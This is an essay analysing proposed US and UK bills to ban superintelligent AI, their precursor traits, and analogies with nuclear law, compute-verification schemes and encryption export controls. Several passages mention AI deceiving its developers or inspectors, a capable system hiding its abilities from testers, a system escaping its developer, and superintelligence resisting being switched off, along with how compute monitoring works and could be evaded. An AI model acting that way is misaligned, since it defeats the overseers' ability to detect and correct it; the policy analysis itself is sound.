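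Another difficulty is that the same system could be classified differently depending on how the regulator divides the domains. Suppose a system beats professionals at programming, mathematics and translation, but not at law, medicine or management. Three out of six is not "most", so the system is not superintelligent. If the regulator splits programming into writing software and finding flaws in it, and the system beats professionals at both, the score becomes four out of seven. The system is then superintelligent, and its developer goes to prison. Splitting medicine into diagnosis and surgery planning as well might reverse the result.

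A legislature could reduce this problem by publishing the list of domains and the human scores that a system must not beat. Developers would then know the limit, though they could also train a system to score just below it on the chosen tests. The department could revise the list, but officials would then change the criminal law whenever they changed a test, which is also troubling.

The bill also defines superintelligence more broadly than the 2025 call for prohibition does. A system that narrowly beat professionals in 60% of domains would qualify under the bill but fall far short of the definition in the Future of Life Institute's preamble, which requires a significant lead over everyone at nearly everything. Max Tegmark gives a still more demanding example in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, describing an AI or group of AIs that together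 are smarter than all eight billion people. Someone who signed the 2025 statement has therefore not necessarily endorsed the ban Sanders and Casar propose.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced an earlier Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would set up an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy. Congress Docket, a site that summarises legislation, reports that the bill's definition of superintelligence includes long-term autonomous operation as well as superhuman cognitive performance. Its definition of advanced AI starts at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, which would need congressional approval. Congress could therefore correct an outdated threshold without writing a new law.

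### The precursor traits

The ban reaches furthest through its rules on precursors. The bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. A system that displays even one of them is forbidden. The traits include the capacity to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- hack into computers
- help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
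- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

These traits are dangerous for different reasons. Helping with a biological weapon or hacking a hospital could kill people even if nobody ever built a superintelligence, so a legislature could justify restricting either without any theory about runaway intelligence. The capacity to do AI research is harmless in itself, but the sponsors fear what the research might produce. Deception and self-modification matter mainly because they could prevent people from noticing or correcting a system's behaviour.

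Some of the traits are also very common if courts read them broadly. A model can deceive humans if it can write a convincing phishing email, which takes much the same skill as writing an honest one. Pluribus, a poker program that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook described in 2019, bluffed well enough to beat professionals, and its training cost about $150 in cloud computing. Nobody wants to imprison its creators, and the obvious fix is to limit the trait to deceiving a system's own developers or inspectors, since that kind of deception could defeat oversight.

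Research acceleration raises a problem of measurement. Let f be the share of research time that goes on a task and s the factor by which AI speeds that task up. The whole project then runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If programming takes 40% of the time in an AI research project and AI makes it ten times faster, the project runs only about 1.6 times as fast. Even if AI did all the programming instantly, the project would run less than 1.7 times as fast, because people would still spend the same hours on everything else. A model could therefore automate a large part of AI research without greatly accelerating it. The listed trait covers systems that "automate or greatly accelerate" the process, so a prosecutor could argue that automating the programming is enough. The defence would answer that programming is only part of the process.

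"Could lead to" is the broadest phrase of all. It does little harm if it only explains why the six traits are on the list. But if a prosecutor could use it to add a seventh trait, almost any advance in reasoning or memory might qualify, since a better general-purpose model is a step towards a much better one. The sponsors' supporting documents are milder in places. Stan reports that the section-by-section summary presents a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign, whereas the bill would make possessing such a system an offence.

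### Applying the bill to GPT-6 Astra

The order of the bill's tests matters for GPT-6 Astra, because Astra probably passes the tests about superintelligence and fails the one about precursors.

1. **The pause.** If Astra took at least 10²⁵ operations to train, as a leading model of 2026 almost certainly did, OpenAI would have to stop developing it until the department had set its rules.
2. **Comparison with humans.** OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that Astra might be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios. That term usually means AI about as capable as a person across most kinds of thinking. If he is right, Astra may "match" human performance and so come close to the definition in the September 3 summary. The bill's text requires more, and the answer would depend on which people and domains a court chose.
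3. **Power.** Nobody has shown that Astra could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Breaking into a hardened browser is a long way from overthrowing a government.
4. **Precursors.** OpenAI itself rated Astra's cyber capability "Critical", so it is hard to see how the model could lack the capacity to hack into computers.
5. **Act and mental state.** OpenAI developed, possesses and deploys Astra. It published its own findings about the model's abilities, so its executives could hardly claim that they had never considered the risk.

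Astra would therefore be illegal even though it is probably not superintelligent. OpenAI's safeguards might not make it legal, because the underlying model still has the skill. OpenAI could argue that a system does not "display" a trait that its safeguards suppress. That argument would be weaker for the version that testers run without safeguards, and the ban also covers internal deployment.

Reason reaches a similar conclusion from the sponsors' own words. In their September press release, Sanders and Casar say that AI models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill lists both traits, and either is enough for a ban. So if the press release is accurate, the bill would outlaw systems that leading laboratories have already developed. Reason adds that people could debate whether METR's recent measurements at Anthropic amount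 to "greatly" accelerating research, but that the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

A court would not treat a press release as proof of what a model can do, and politicians often describe technology loosely. The sponsors could say that "automate research" in their statement means automating some of it, while the offence requires automating much more. This reply is reasonably convincing for research but weak for hacking, where the evidence comes from the developer's tests.

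Tom's Guide is calmer and says the bill would not automatically ban every existing chatbot. Both accounts can be right. A small model that answers questions about train times has none of the listed traits, unless the ability to write a persuasive falsehood counts as one. Frontier models are more likely to have several.

The wide coverage seems to be at least partly deliberate. Casar said in the press release that the bill would "immediately halt other dangerous AI capabilities", and gave biochemical weapons and AI that develops new AI as examples. On a call with reporters, he said it would not pause all AI and mentioned possible medical breakthroughs. The sponsors may want companies to remove the dangerous abilities and keep the rest of each model, since the new department would supervise such removals. However, it is doubtful that companies could reliably remove hacking ability, because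 it overlaps so much with ordinary programming.

For the same reason, the bill's title is somewhat misleading. The bill covers current commercial products, but a voter who hears about a ban on superintelligence will probably imagine a machine far beyond any that exists. Supporters would do better to openly defend including current products.

### Casar's narrower bill

Casar suggested a smaller measure in November 2026. He posted "Ban RSI" on X, referring to recursive self-improvement, and then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against it would be "a really important priority" for the new Congress. He thought it might even attract Republican support. When asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

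Reason objects that the Act is a poor template for this purpose because it mentions "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it. The trait about AI research comes closest, but it describes what a model can do. A company that owned a model capable of improving its successor would therefore break the law even if it used the model only to answer customers' questions.

A narrower bill could forbid the process instead, for example by prohibiting a company from letting AI systems design, train and approve their own successors without a person's authorisation at each stage. Casar described the danger in nearly these terms on the September call, when he spoke of models that build more advanced versions of themselves without human input, and the press release refers to AI developing new AI "instead of humans". Such a rule would keep ordinary programming assistants legal, and inspectors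 could check compliance using records of who approved each training run.

Under this approach, human approval can become a formality. If an AI system writes the code, runs the experiments and recommends the next model, a manager can satisfy the rule by approving the changes without understanding them. A stricter bill could require the manager to understand the changes, but understanding is hard to measure, and the law would then slow down much more of the industry. The narrow ban also wouldn't stop a developer from reaching superintelligence by conventional means. It would still be easier to defend than the full Act, because people could tell in advance which activity was illegal.

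### Whether such a law makes intelligence a crime

Under these bills, a person or company could be prosecuted for developing, possessing, funding or deploying a banned AI system. The system itself would not be prosecuted, so the claim that the bills make intelligence a crime is false if taken literally.

American constitutional law recognises this distinction. In *Robinson v. California* (1962), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made it a crime to be addicted to narcotics. A state could punish people for buying or possessing drugs, but not for being addicted to them. The Sanders and Casar bill resembles a law against possession. It would be more like the California law if it punished programmers for having the talent to build superintelligence.

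In *Why Is It Wrong to Punish Thought?* (2018), the legal philosopher Gabriel Mendlow argues that the state may punish only what it would in principle be entitled to stop by force. It may not forcibly control what someone thinks, so it may not punish the thought either. He finds two common explanations inadequate, that thoughts are harmless and that nobody can prove them, because a firm intention to kill is dangerous and a diary or confession may prove it. Officials can stop a training run by switching off a data centre without interfering with anyone's mind, and the engineers remain free to think about superintelligence. Mendlow's argument would therefore apply to the bill only if the AI system itself had a right to mental freedom, which is not what most critics of the bill have in mind.

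A better version of the charge concerns the trigger. The law would forbid ordinary acts, such as owning software or financing a company, because the software has a certain ability. Nobody would have to misuse it or be hurt by it. Criminal law already does something similar in several ways, and the differences are important:

| Offence | What the prosecutor proves | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | A substantial step towards a particular crime | Intent to commit that crime |
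| Reckless endangerment | Conduct that may put someone in danger of death or serious injury | Recklessness about the danger |
| Possession of a machine gun | Having an unregistered weapon of that kind | Knowledge of the features that make it one |
| Possession of smallpox | Having the virus without authorisation | Knowledge |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Developing, possessing, funding or deploying a forbidden system | Recklessness or intent |

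The law of attempt is the worst fit because it depends on intent. A man who buys a gun and waits outside his enemy's house is guilty because he means to commit murder. Most AI developers do not want to destroy humanity, and many say they want to cure diseases, so the law of attempt would cover almost none of them.

Endangerment is a closer comparison, since the offender need not want anyone to be hurt. But the legal alcohol limit for drivers rests on decades of crash statistics, which a legislature can use to defend it. No comparable record exists for systems that accelerate AI research or exceed humans in most domains. The dispute is over whether these systems are dangerous enough to ban, and supporters cannot settle it just by naming the law after the danger. The bill also allows 20 years in prison, whereas reckless endangerment is only a misdemeanour in the Model Penal Code, the American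 Law Institute's influential template for state laws.

Possession offences are the best comparison. Since 2004, American federal law has forbidden unauthorised possession of the smallpox virus, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. Prosecutors do not have to show that the owner planned to release it. Few people say that this law makes biology a crime. The virus has almost no legitimate private use, and its effects are well known. The statute also defines it precisely, including altered versions that share more than 85% of its gene sequence, and a laboratory can check whether a sample meets that definition.

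A forbidden AI system is harder to identify than a machine gun, and more useful. The Supreme Court considered the problem of identification in *Staples v. United States* (1994), in which a man said he did not know that his rifle had been modified to fire automatically. The Court held that the government had to prove he knew about the features that made it a machine gun, partly because many Americans innocently own ordinary rifles. Many people also use AI innocently, and someone who downloads a model for translation might not know that it can find flaws in operating systems. The recklessness requirement gives that person some protection, but less than a knowledge requirement would.

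### The harm principle and remote harms

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) sets out the best-known limit on criminal law, that society may restrict people against their will only to prevent harm to others. Mill thought a definite risk of damage to others could justify interference before anyone was hurt.

Mill also discussed the sale of poisons. If people used poisons only for murder, he wrote, a government could rightly ban their manufacture and sale. But poisons also have innocent and useful purposes, and a ban would stop those too. He preferred warning labels and a register in which the seller recorded the buyer's name and reason for buying. By that reasoning, general-purpose models that can hack call for access controls and a record of users, because defenders need the same ability. A ban would be appropriate for a system whose only real use was to overthrow governments. Superintelligence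 falls between these cases. It could be used for medicine as well as conquest, but Mill's example assumes that people decide how a poison is used, and a superintelligence might make that decision itself.

Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher, developed the principle further in *Harm to Others* (1984). He argued that a restriction can be justified at a lower probability of harm when the harm is graver, but needs a stronger case when the conduct is more valuable. Precautionary arguments use a similar calculation, so both face the same uncertainty about the numbers. Feinberg's account does rule out the simple objection that the state may never punish people for harm that has not happened.

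In *Extending the Harm Principle* (1996), Andrew von Hirsch asked when it is fair to blame someone for a harm that is several steps away. He was particularly worried about harms that depend on another person's later choice. A shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife does not usually share the blame if the customer stabs someone with it, but would if the shopkeeper had encouraged the stabbing.

This objection is weak against a ban on superintelligence itself. A system could escape its developer and cause a disaster without any other person making a choice between the escape and the harm. A defendant might argue that the system made the choice, but courts hold the owner of an escaped tiger responsible even though the owner could argue the same about the tiger.

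The objection is stronger against the precursor rules. Suppose a company builds a model that can speed up AI research and uses it to improve weather forecasts. Catastrophe would follow only if someone else obtained the model, used it to develop a much more powerful one and then lost control of the result. The law would punish the company for choices that other people had not yet made. Supporters can answer that trained models are easy to copy, and that a company that creates one should expect people to try to steal it. This is a better argument for a duty to guard the model than for a long prison sentence for building it.

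Help with biological weapons is an exception among the precursors. The harm still depends on someone else's choice, but the step from a usable design to mass death is shorter, and the skill has fewer innocent uses. The bill treats this trait the same way as self-modification, and a better draft would probably separate them.

### The American rule against vague crimes

A criminal law in the United States must give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids and must not leave police and prosecutors to decide what that is. Courts strike down laws that fail this test as void for vagueness. Raus's complaint that superintelligence has no settled definition therefore has legal weight as well as political appeal.

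*Johnson v. United States* (2015) is the most useful precedent. Congress had increased the sentences of people with earlier convictions for violent felonies, which it defined to include any crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". To apply this clause, judges had to imagine how someone would ordinarily commit the crime and then estimate how dangerous that would be. The Supreme Court held that this was too uncertain. It also said that laws may generally use words such as "substantial risk" when a jury applies them to what the defendant actually did.

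On that reasoning, some parts of the bill would be more likely than others to survive in court. The hacking trait is fairly safe, because a jury could hear evidence about whether a particular model hacked into particular computers. "Greatly accelerate" is less precise, but experts could testify about how long the research took with and without the model. "Could lead to" is the most vulnerable, because the jury would have to imagine a future system and estimate how much the present one might contribute to it. The comparison with human performance in "most domains or tasks" is also doubtful, since two competent experts could divide the domains differently and reach opposite conclusions.

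The recklessness requirement helps the government somewhat, because the Supreme Court has recognised that requiring a guilty state of mind can reduce the problem of notice. But it does not remove the problem, because people cannot consciously disregard the risk of breaking a rule if no one can tell them roughly what it prohibits. The new department could publish tests and thresholds, and prosecutors could charge only companies that ignored them. Congress could also write those tests into the offence from the start, which would take longer but protect defendants better.

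The bill's compute threshold is its most legally secure part and would almost certainly survive a legal challenge, because it is a plain number. But the threshold is only a proxy, and it is the part of the bill least closely connected to what the sponsors fear.

### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September 2026. The bill would ban AI systems with the power to neutralise or displace public authorities, such as the government, the police or the courts. A model without that power could remain legal even if it outperformed every mathematician in the world.

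Unlike the American definition, the British one does not require anyone to count cognitive domains or decide which human sets the standard. It is also harder to accuse the British bill of making intelligence a crime, because its ban depends on a system's power over the state. By Mill's reasoning, such a ban is easier to justify, since few people have an innocent reason to own a machine that can displace a government. But a developer might not be able to build a very capable general system without also giving it that power, in which case the ban would stop innocent uses of the system too.

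Lawyers' main objection is that a definition by outcome may take effect too late. The clearest proof that a system can displace public authorities would be that it had done so, and by then there might be no court left to enforce the law. Before then, a prosecutor would have to rely on predictions. Testers could have the system attack a simulation of a government's networks, but success there might not carry over to a real country with backup systems and an army. Failure would not be very reassuring either, because a capable system might hide its abilities.

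The outcome also depends on the target, since the same system might paralyse a small state with poorly protected computers and fail against a large one. A narrow hacking system might disable a tax office and a police database for weeks without being generally intelligent. Whether that "neutralises" a public authority depends on how long the damage must last and how many institutions it must reach. The American bill's test about disempowering humanity has the same difficulty, but its comparison with human performance could apply earlier.

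Like the American bill, Sobel's covers precursors. This is a sensible response to the danger of acting too late, but Parliament would have to decide which lesser abilities lead towards the power to displace a government. Testers could check for a short list of specific abilities, such as an AI system's ability to copy itself onto other computers without permission. If the bill instead covered anything that might contribute, it would have the same problem as "could lead to".

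British law generally permits punishment for creating a risk, even if no harm is shown. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect the public from risks as far as is reasonably practicable. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the Science Museum in London, whose poorly maintained cooling towers could have spread the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease. Prosecutors did not have to prove that anyone had inhaled the bacteria. But an employer can avoid conviction in such a case by showing that it took all reasonably practicable precautions. A complete ban on a type of AI gives a careful developer no equivalent defence, and supporters of the ban would say that no precaution is yet good enough.

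Sobel's bill has little chance without the government's help. More than 70 parliamentarians signed a letter urging action on superintelligence, but the government refused to support a ban. The Commons set the second reading, at which members debate a bill's general principles, for Friday, November 13, 2026. It usually spends Fridays on bills from members outside the government, most of which never become law. If debate on an earlier bill uses up the time, a single member can stop the next one by calling out "object".

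## The control of nuclear weapons technology

American nuclear law is the closest existing model for a ban on superintelligence, because it forbids private citizens to build a certain kind of machine whether or not they intend to use it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 (U.S. Code, *The Public Health and Welfare*) makes it a crime to knowingly take part in developing, making or possessing an atomic weapon, except in the government's own weapons programme. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant harmed anyone or planned to.

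The ban covers weapons, not every use of atomic energy. A related statute, *50 USC 47f*, defines an atomic weapon as a device that uses atomic energy and whose principal purpose is to be a weapon or to help develop one. A nuclear power station also uses atomic energy, but it falls outside this definition because its principal purpose is to make electricity. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has no similar purpose test for precursors to superintelligence, so a model that can hack would be illegal whatever its developer built it for.

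Nuclear law is more lenient about the ingredients of a bomb than about the bomb itself. Under the U.S. Code's *Unauthorized dealings in special nuclear material*, people may own or trade plutonium and enriched uranium with a licence. Reactors and enrichment plants also need licences. The U.S. Code also requires Americans to get permission before helping to produce such material abroad, either under a cooperation agreement or from the Secretary of Energy.

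### The 20-year comparison

In their September 3 summary, Sanders and Casar describe their 20-year maximum sentence as "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". The current penalties are quite different:

| Offence | State of mind | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Developing or possessing an atomic weapon | Knowledge | 25 years to life |
| Handling bomb material or running a reactor without a licence | Wilfulness | Up to 10 years |
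| The same, to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | Intent | Up to life |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Recklessness or intent | Up to 20 years |

The bill's 20-year maximum is five years below the 25-year minimum for developing a nuclear weapon. According to the U.S. Code, that minimum rises to 30 years if the offender uses the weapon or threatens to, and the sentence is life if anyone dies. Before Congress added the 25-year minimum in 2004, the usual maximum was ten years, so the sponsors' comparison would have been closer. The Act still sets a 20-year maximum for miscellaneous violations committed with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, but developing a weapon has its own penalty.

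In other respects the bill is harsher than nuclear law. Its penalties apply to reckless developers, whereas the nuclear weapons offence requires knowledge. A developer whose model had a single precursor trait could also get 20 years, twice the maximum for someone who kept plutonium without a licence but had no hostile intent. Following the nuclear example would mean reserving the severe sentence for superintelligence itself and licensing the precursors.

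### Quantities that inspectors can measure

Severe penalties are easier to defend when people can tell what is illegal, and nuclear regulators can usually determine this by weighing and testing a sample. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction in a bomb, and enrichment raises that share. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* gives 3.5% to 5% for typical reactor fuel and about 90% for weapons-grade uranium. Uranium at 20% or more counts as highly enriched, and someone with enough of it and the necessary skill could make a weapon.

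A plant that has enriched uranium to the 20% threshold has done roughly nine-tenths of the work needed to reach 90%, a level suitable for bombs. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. The plant has to remove about 965 of the others to reach 20%, and only about 27 more to reach 90%.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. It plans inspections around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It also estimates how long a country with the necessary equipment would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb:

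| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These figures are partly conventions. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA, which is short of money, adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, so the choice is political as well as technical. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites a proposal to cut the figures to about an eighth, which would lower the one for plutonium to 1 kg. The Union of Concerned Scientists thinks that uranium enriched to just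 below 20% is probably usable in a weapon too.

Critics of the limits on nuclear material disagree about how many kilograms are dangerous, but they agree on which materials to weigh. A kilogram of plutonium is also as dangerous now as it was in 1945. People who want to limit AI have no similar agreement on what to measure. A training-compute threshold is as easy to state as a weight, but it becomes less effective as training methods improve, because developers can reach the same capability with less compute.

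### Secrets that are "born classified"

The Atomic Energy Act also restricts information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to generate energy. The Act calls this information "Restricted Data". Quist's *Security Classification of Information* explains that it is "born classified", so it is secret without an official having to classify it, even if the government does not own it. A physicist who worked out a bomb design alone would hold Restricted Data as soon as she wrote it down. If she gave it to someone with reason to believe it would be used to injure the United States, she could be imprisoned under the U.S. Code for up to ten years, or for life if she intended that injury.

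The first draft of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the predecessor of the current Act, would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technology. Legislators found it hard to separate the two and ended up controlling nearly everything. A law restricting AI's ability to hack would face the same problem, because that ability is hard to separate from ordinary programming.

Scientists restricted nuclear knowledge before anyone had built a bomb. In 1940, physicists in the United States withheld several papers on fission, including one showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made their own measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, but they could never get enough of it. Quist thinks the German programme might have gone quite differently if they had seen the American result.

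The physicists' secrecy is a better precedent for acting before harm than any nuclear treaty, because it began before anyone had seen an atomic explosion. But the physicists wanted to keep the bomb from Nazi Germany, and the United States went on to build it. Their secrecy may have slowed a rival, but it did not stop the technology from being developed.

### *United States v. Progressive*

The government tested its power over nuclear knowledge in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had used only public sources. His editors sent the article to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy but refused to make the cuts that officials wanted, and the government took them to court. Goodale (1979) noted in *‘Born Classified’* that the government's theory did not require it to show that anyone had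 leaked the information or that an official had ever classified it.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren (1979) doubted that the magazine's article was a do-it-yourself guide to the hydrogen bomb. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote, because the work also takes heavy industry and skilled scientists. But he thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid blind alleys and get a bomb sooner. He barred publication, citing a "disparity of risk". A mistaken ban could be corrected later, but mistakenly allowing publication might lead to nuclear annihilation.

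Supporters of a ban on superintelligence reason much as Warren did, and their argument can have the same weakness as his. An injunction reduces the risk only if it keeps the information from people who would use it. In June the defendants returned to court with evidence that two government reports on hydrogen bomb design had been on open shelves in the library at Los Alamos after officials declassified them by mistake. Warren could not tell whether foreign scientists had read them, and he kept the injunction in place.

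Charles Hansen, a private citizen, revealed the secret anyway in a letter to a senator, which a newspaper printed. According to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, the government then abandoned the case, an appeals court lifted the injunction, and the magazine published the article in November. *The H-Bomb Case* records that the restraint lasted six months and 19 days. No higher court decided whether Warren was right, so it remains uncertain how far the government may suppress private writing about a dangerous technology. A ban on publishing AI research would raise the same constitutional question, while a limit on the use of chips would probably avoid most of it.

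### How far the comparison with AI holds

*The Progressive* lost its secret to the newspapers, but a reader still needed plutonium and a good deal of industry to build the bomb. A thief who copies a trained AI model already has the finished product. Ease of copying is one of several differences:

| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Large numbers of AI chips |
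| Mechanism of harm | A chain reaction that physicists can calculate | Disputed |
| Harm before the main controls | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Break-ins, but no catastrophe |
| Civilian value | Electricity, from a machine that is not a bomb | Often from the same model that poses the danger |
| Copying | Every bomb needs more material | A trained model copies like any other file |

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy point out that AI is useful across the economy, that software is hard to detect, that private companies do much of the development, and that experts disagree about the risk. Hatz replies that comparing different things can still be useful, because finding that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. That is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it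 does not show that governments should copy nuclear law.

For a ban, the most important difference between nuclear weapons and general-purpose AI is probably civilian value. A country can give up nuclear weapons and keep its power stations, but a company that gives up a general-purpose model because the model can hack also loses its ordinary uses. Enrichment plants are a closer match, since the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Nuclear law generally regulates these plants through licences and inspections, which again suggests licensing general-purpose AI.

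In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), published by the defence think tank RUSI, former British Defence Secretary Des Browne makes one of the better arguments for comparing superintelligence to nuclear weapons. He considers the threat similar in scale to nuclear war and argues that no government has an interest in a technology nobody can control. He recalls that before the first nuclear test in 1945, some of the scientists worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and the test went ahead after they calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely. Browne says nobody has done a similarly reassuring calculation for superintelligence.

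Some Manhattan Project scientists feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they understood the physics well enough to work out before the Trinity test that it would not. A sceptic could cite this as a case of serious scientists having a frightening idea that turned out to be wrong. AI researchers have no comparable theory to settle their dispute, so neither side can be as confident as those scientists were.

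Browne accepts that the analogy is imperfect. A nuclear weapon cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being switched off, and he thinks superintelligence could do all three. If so, AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons, but experience with them is a less reliable guide to controlling it. Deterrence works on governments because they have cities and people to lose, and it is unclear what would deter a superintelligence.

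The history of the treaties is less encouraging for anyone who wants a global ban before a disaster. In 1946, the year after Hiroshima, Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act, and the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled the raw materials and all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. According to one of the studies that Hatz reviews, Moscow saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Both superpowers did agree to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries renounce nuclear weapons. By then they could destroy each other, and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

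Nuclear law restricts each owner before that owner causes harm. But governments adopted it after the weapon had killed many thousands of people, so it supports advance restriction only in the weaker sense. China might see an American proposal to freeze AI development as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan, as an attempt to preserve an American lead, especially if American companies were ahead at the time.

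### Checking what the chips are doing

The comparison works best for control of the scarce input. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA as among the strongest precedents, because they combine legal promises with independent inspection. AI chips do not give off radiation that inspectors could detect, but thousands of them in one place use a lot of electricity and produce a lot of heat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that regulations would ideally ban dangerous AI directly. Since nobody understands the dangers well enough to do so, it proposes checking for large training runs instead and exempting hardware too weak to support one, such as a personal computer.

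Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspectors' work into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared data centres are doing what their operators claim, and they have to look for undeclared ones. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways of doing this:

- security features inside the chips, which could record what the chips run
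- taps on the cables between chips
- sensors such as power meters
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Sensors would make it possible to compare the work a data centre's chips could have done with the work its operator reports. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second could do about 8 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. If power readings show that the chips were busy throughout, but the operator can account for only 7 × 10²⁵ operations, the remaining 10²⁵ or so are enough for a training run at the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill.

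Small percentage errors become serious at larger sites. With a million chips, a 1% error over the same period would be about 8 × 10²⁵ operations, eight times the threshold. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem. At a plant that separated 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors can weigh the plutonium again later, but computing leaves nothing comparable to measure, so monitors would have to record it as it happened.

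Inspectors would also have to distinguish training a new model from running an old one. Large-scale training requires many chips to exchange data constantly, while a chatbot can often run on a small group of chips. Scher and colleagues propose limits on data rates that would let a data centre keep serving existing models, though it would struggle to train a large new one. They note that the IAEA already supplements its inspections with round-the-clock surveillance. The data-rate limits would become less reliable if developers found ways to train with less communication between chips.

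The search for hidden sites may be harder. The IAEA used to concentrate on declared facilities, but it had to rethink its approach in the 1990s after undeclared nuclear material was found in countries that already had inspection agreements. It now considers each country's nuclear activities as a whole, and a 1997 model agreement gives it more information and access. An AI inspectorate would also have to look beyond declared sites, by tracking chips from the factory onwards, including those that companies sold before any agreement.

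Much of the necessary technology does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could evade the technical methods until researchers improve them substantially. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Governments would also worry that a rival could use its monitoring equipment to steal their models. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides vet the devices and that the analysis stay confidential. These measures should help, but nobody has tested them at this scale.

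Even a perfect inspection would show only that a developer had obeyed the technical rule. An IAEA inspector who finds no missing plutonium has good evidence that nobody has used that plutonium in a bomb. Finding no AI training run above the limit is weaker evidence of safety, because a smaller model might still be dangerous. Baker and colleagues accept that choosing a rule that matches the danger is a separate problem, and better chip monitoring will not solve it.

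## Export controls on encryption

During the Cold War and into the 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption as a munition. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Americans could use any encryption at home, but to export it they generally needed a licence from the State Department, which also licensed exports of tanks and missiles. Officials did not have to show that a particular customer would misuse the encryption. The restricted software, unlike plutonium, could be copied at almost no cost.

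The federal appeals court decision in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (9th Cir. 1999) quotes a senior State Department official making the government's case. The official warned that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would use exported encryption to hide messages that American intelligence agencies needed to read.

Opponents replied that the same software protects bank transfers, trade secrets and dissidents. Human rights groups used an American program called PGP to hide the names of witnesses from hostile governments. Foreigners could also write their own encryption software. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. If a smuggler bought one of these instead of an American product, an American company lost a sale and the smuggler's messages were no easier to read. The government's best reply was that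 most people use whatever comes with their computer, so weak encryption in popular American software would keep many messages readable.

### The 40-bit limit

From 1992, companies could get quick approval to export some mass-market software if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits. A bit is a zero or a one, so a 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. Someone without the key can try every value until the message makes sense. Each extra bit doubles that work but barely slows encryption for the message's owner.

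The table assumes a speed of 90 billion keys a second. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, built a machine about that fast for less than $250,000.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 thousand trillion | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 18 million trillion | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²⁰ years |

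In January 1997 RSA Data Security, an American encryption company, offered prizes for breaking messages encrypted with keys of various lengths. Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, linked about 250 computers and found the 40-bit key in three and a half hours. In June, volunteers who had pooled thousands of computers over the internet found a 56-bit key after about three months. In July 1998 the EFF's machine found another 56-bit key in 56 hours.

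At the end of 1996, the government had raised its limit from 40 to 56 bits for companies that promised to develop key recovery, a way for officials to obtain keys. Trying every key now took 65,536 times as long, but the volunteers found a 56-bit key within six months by recruiting more computers.

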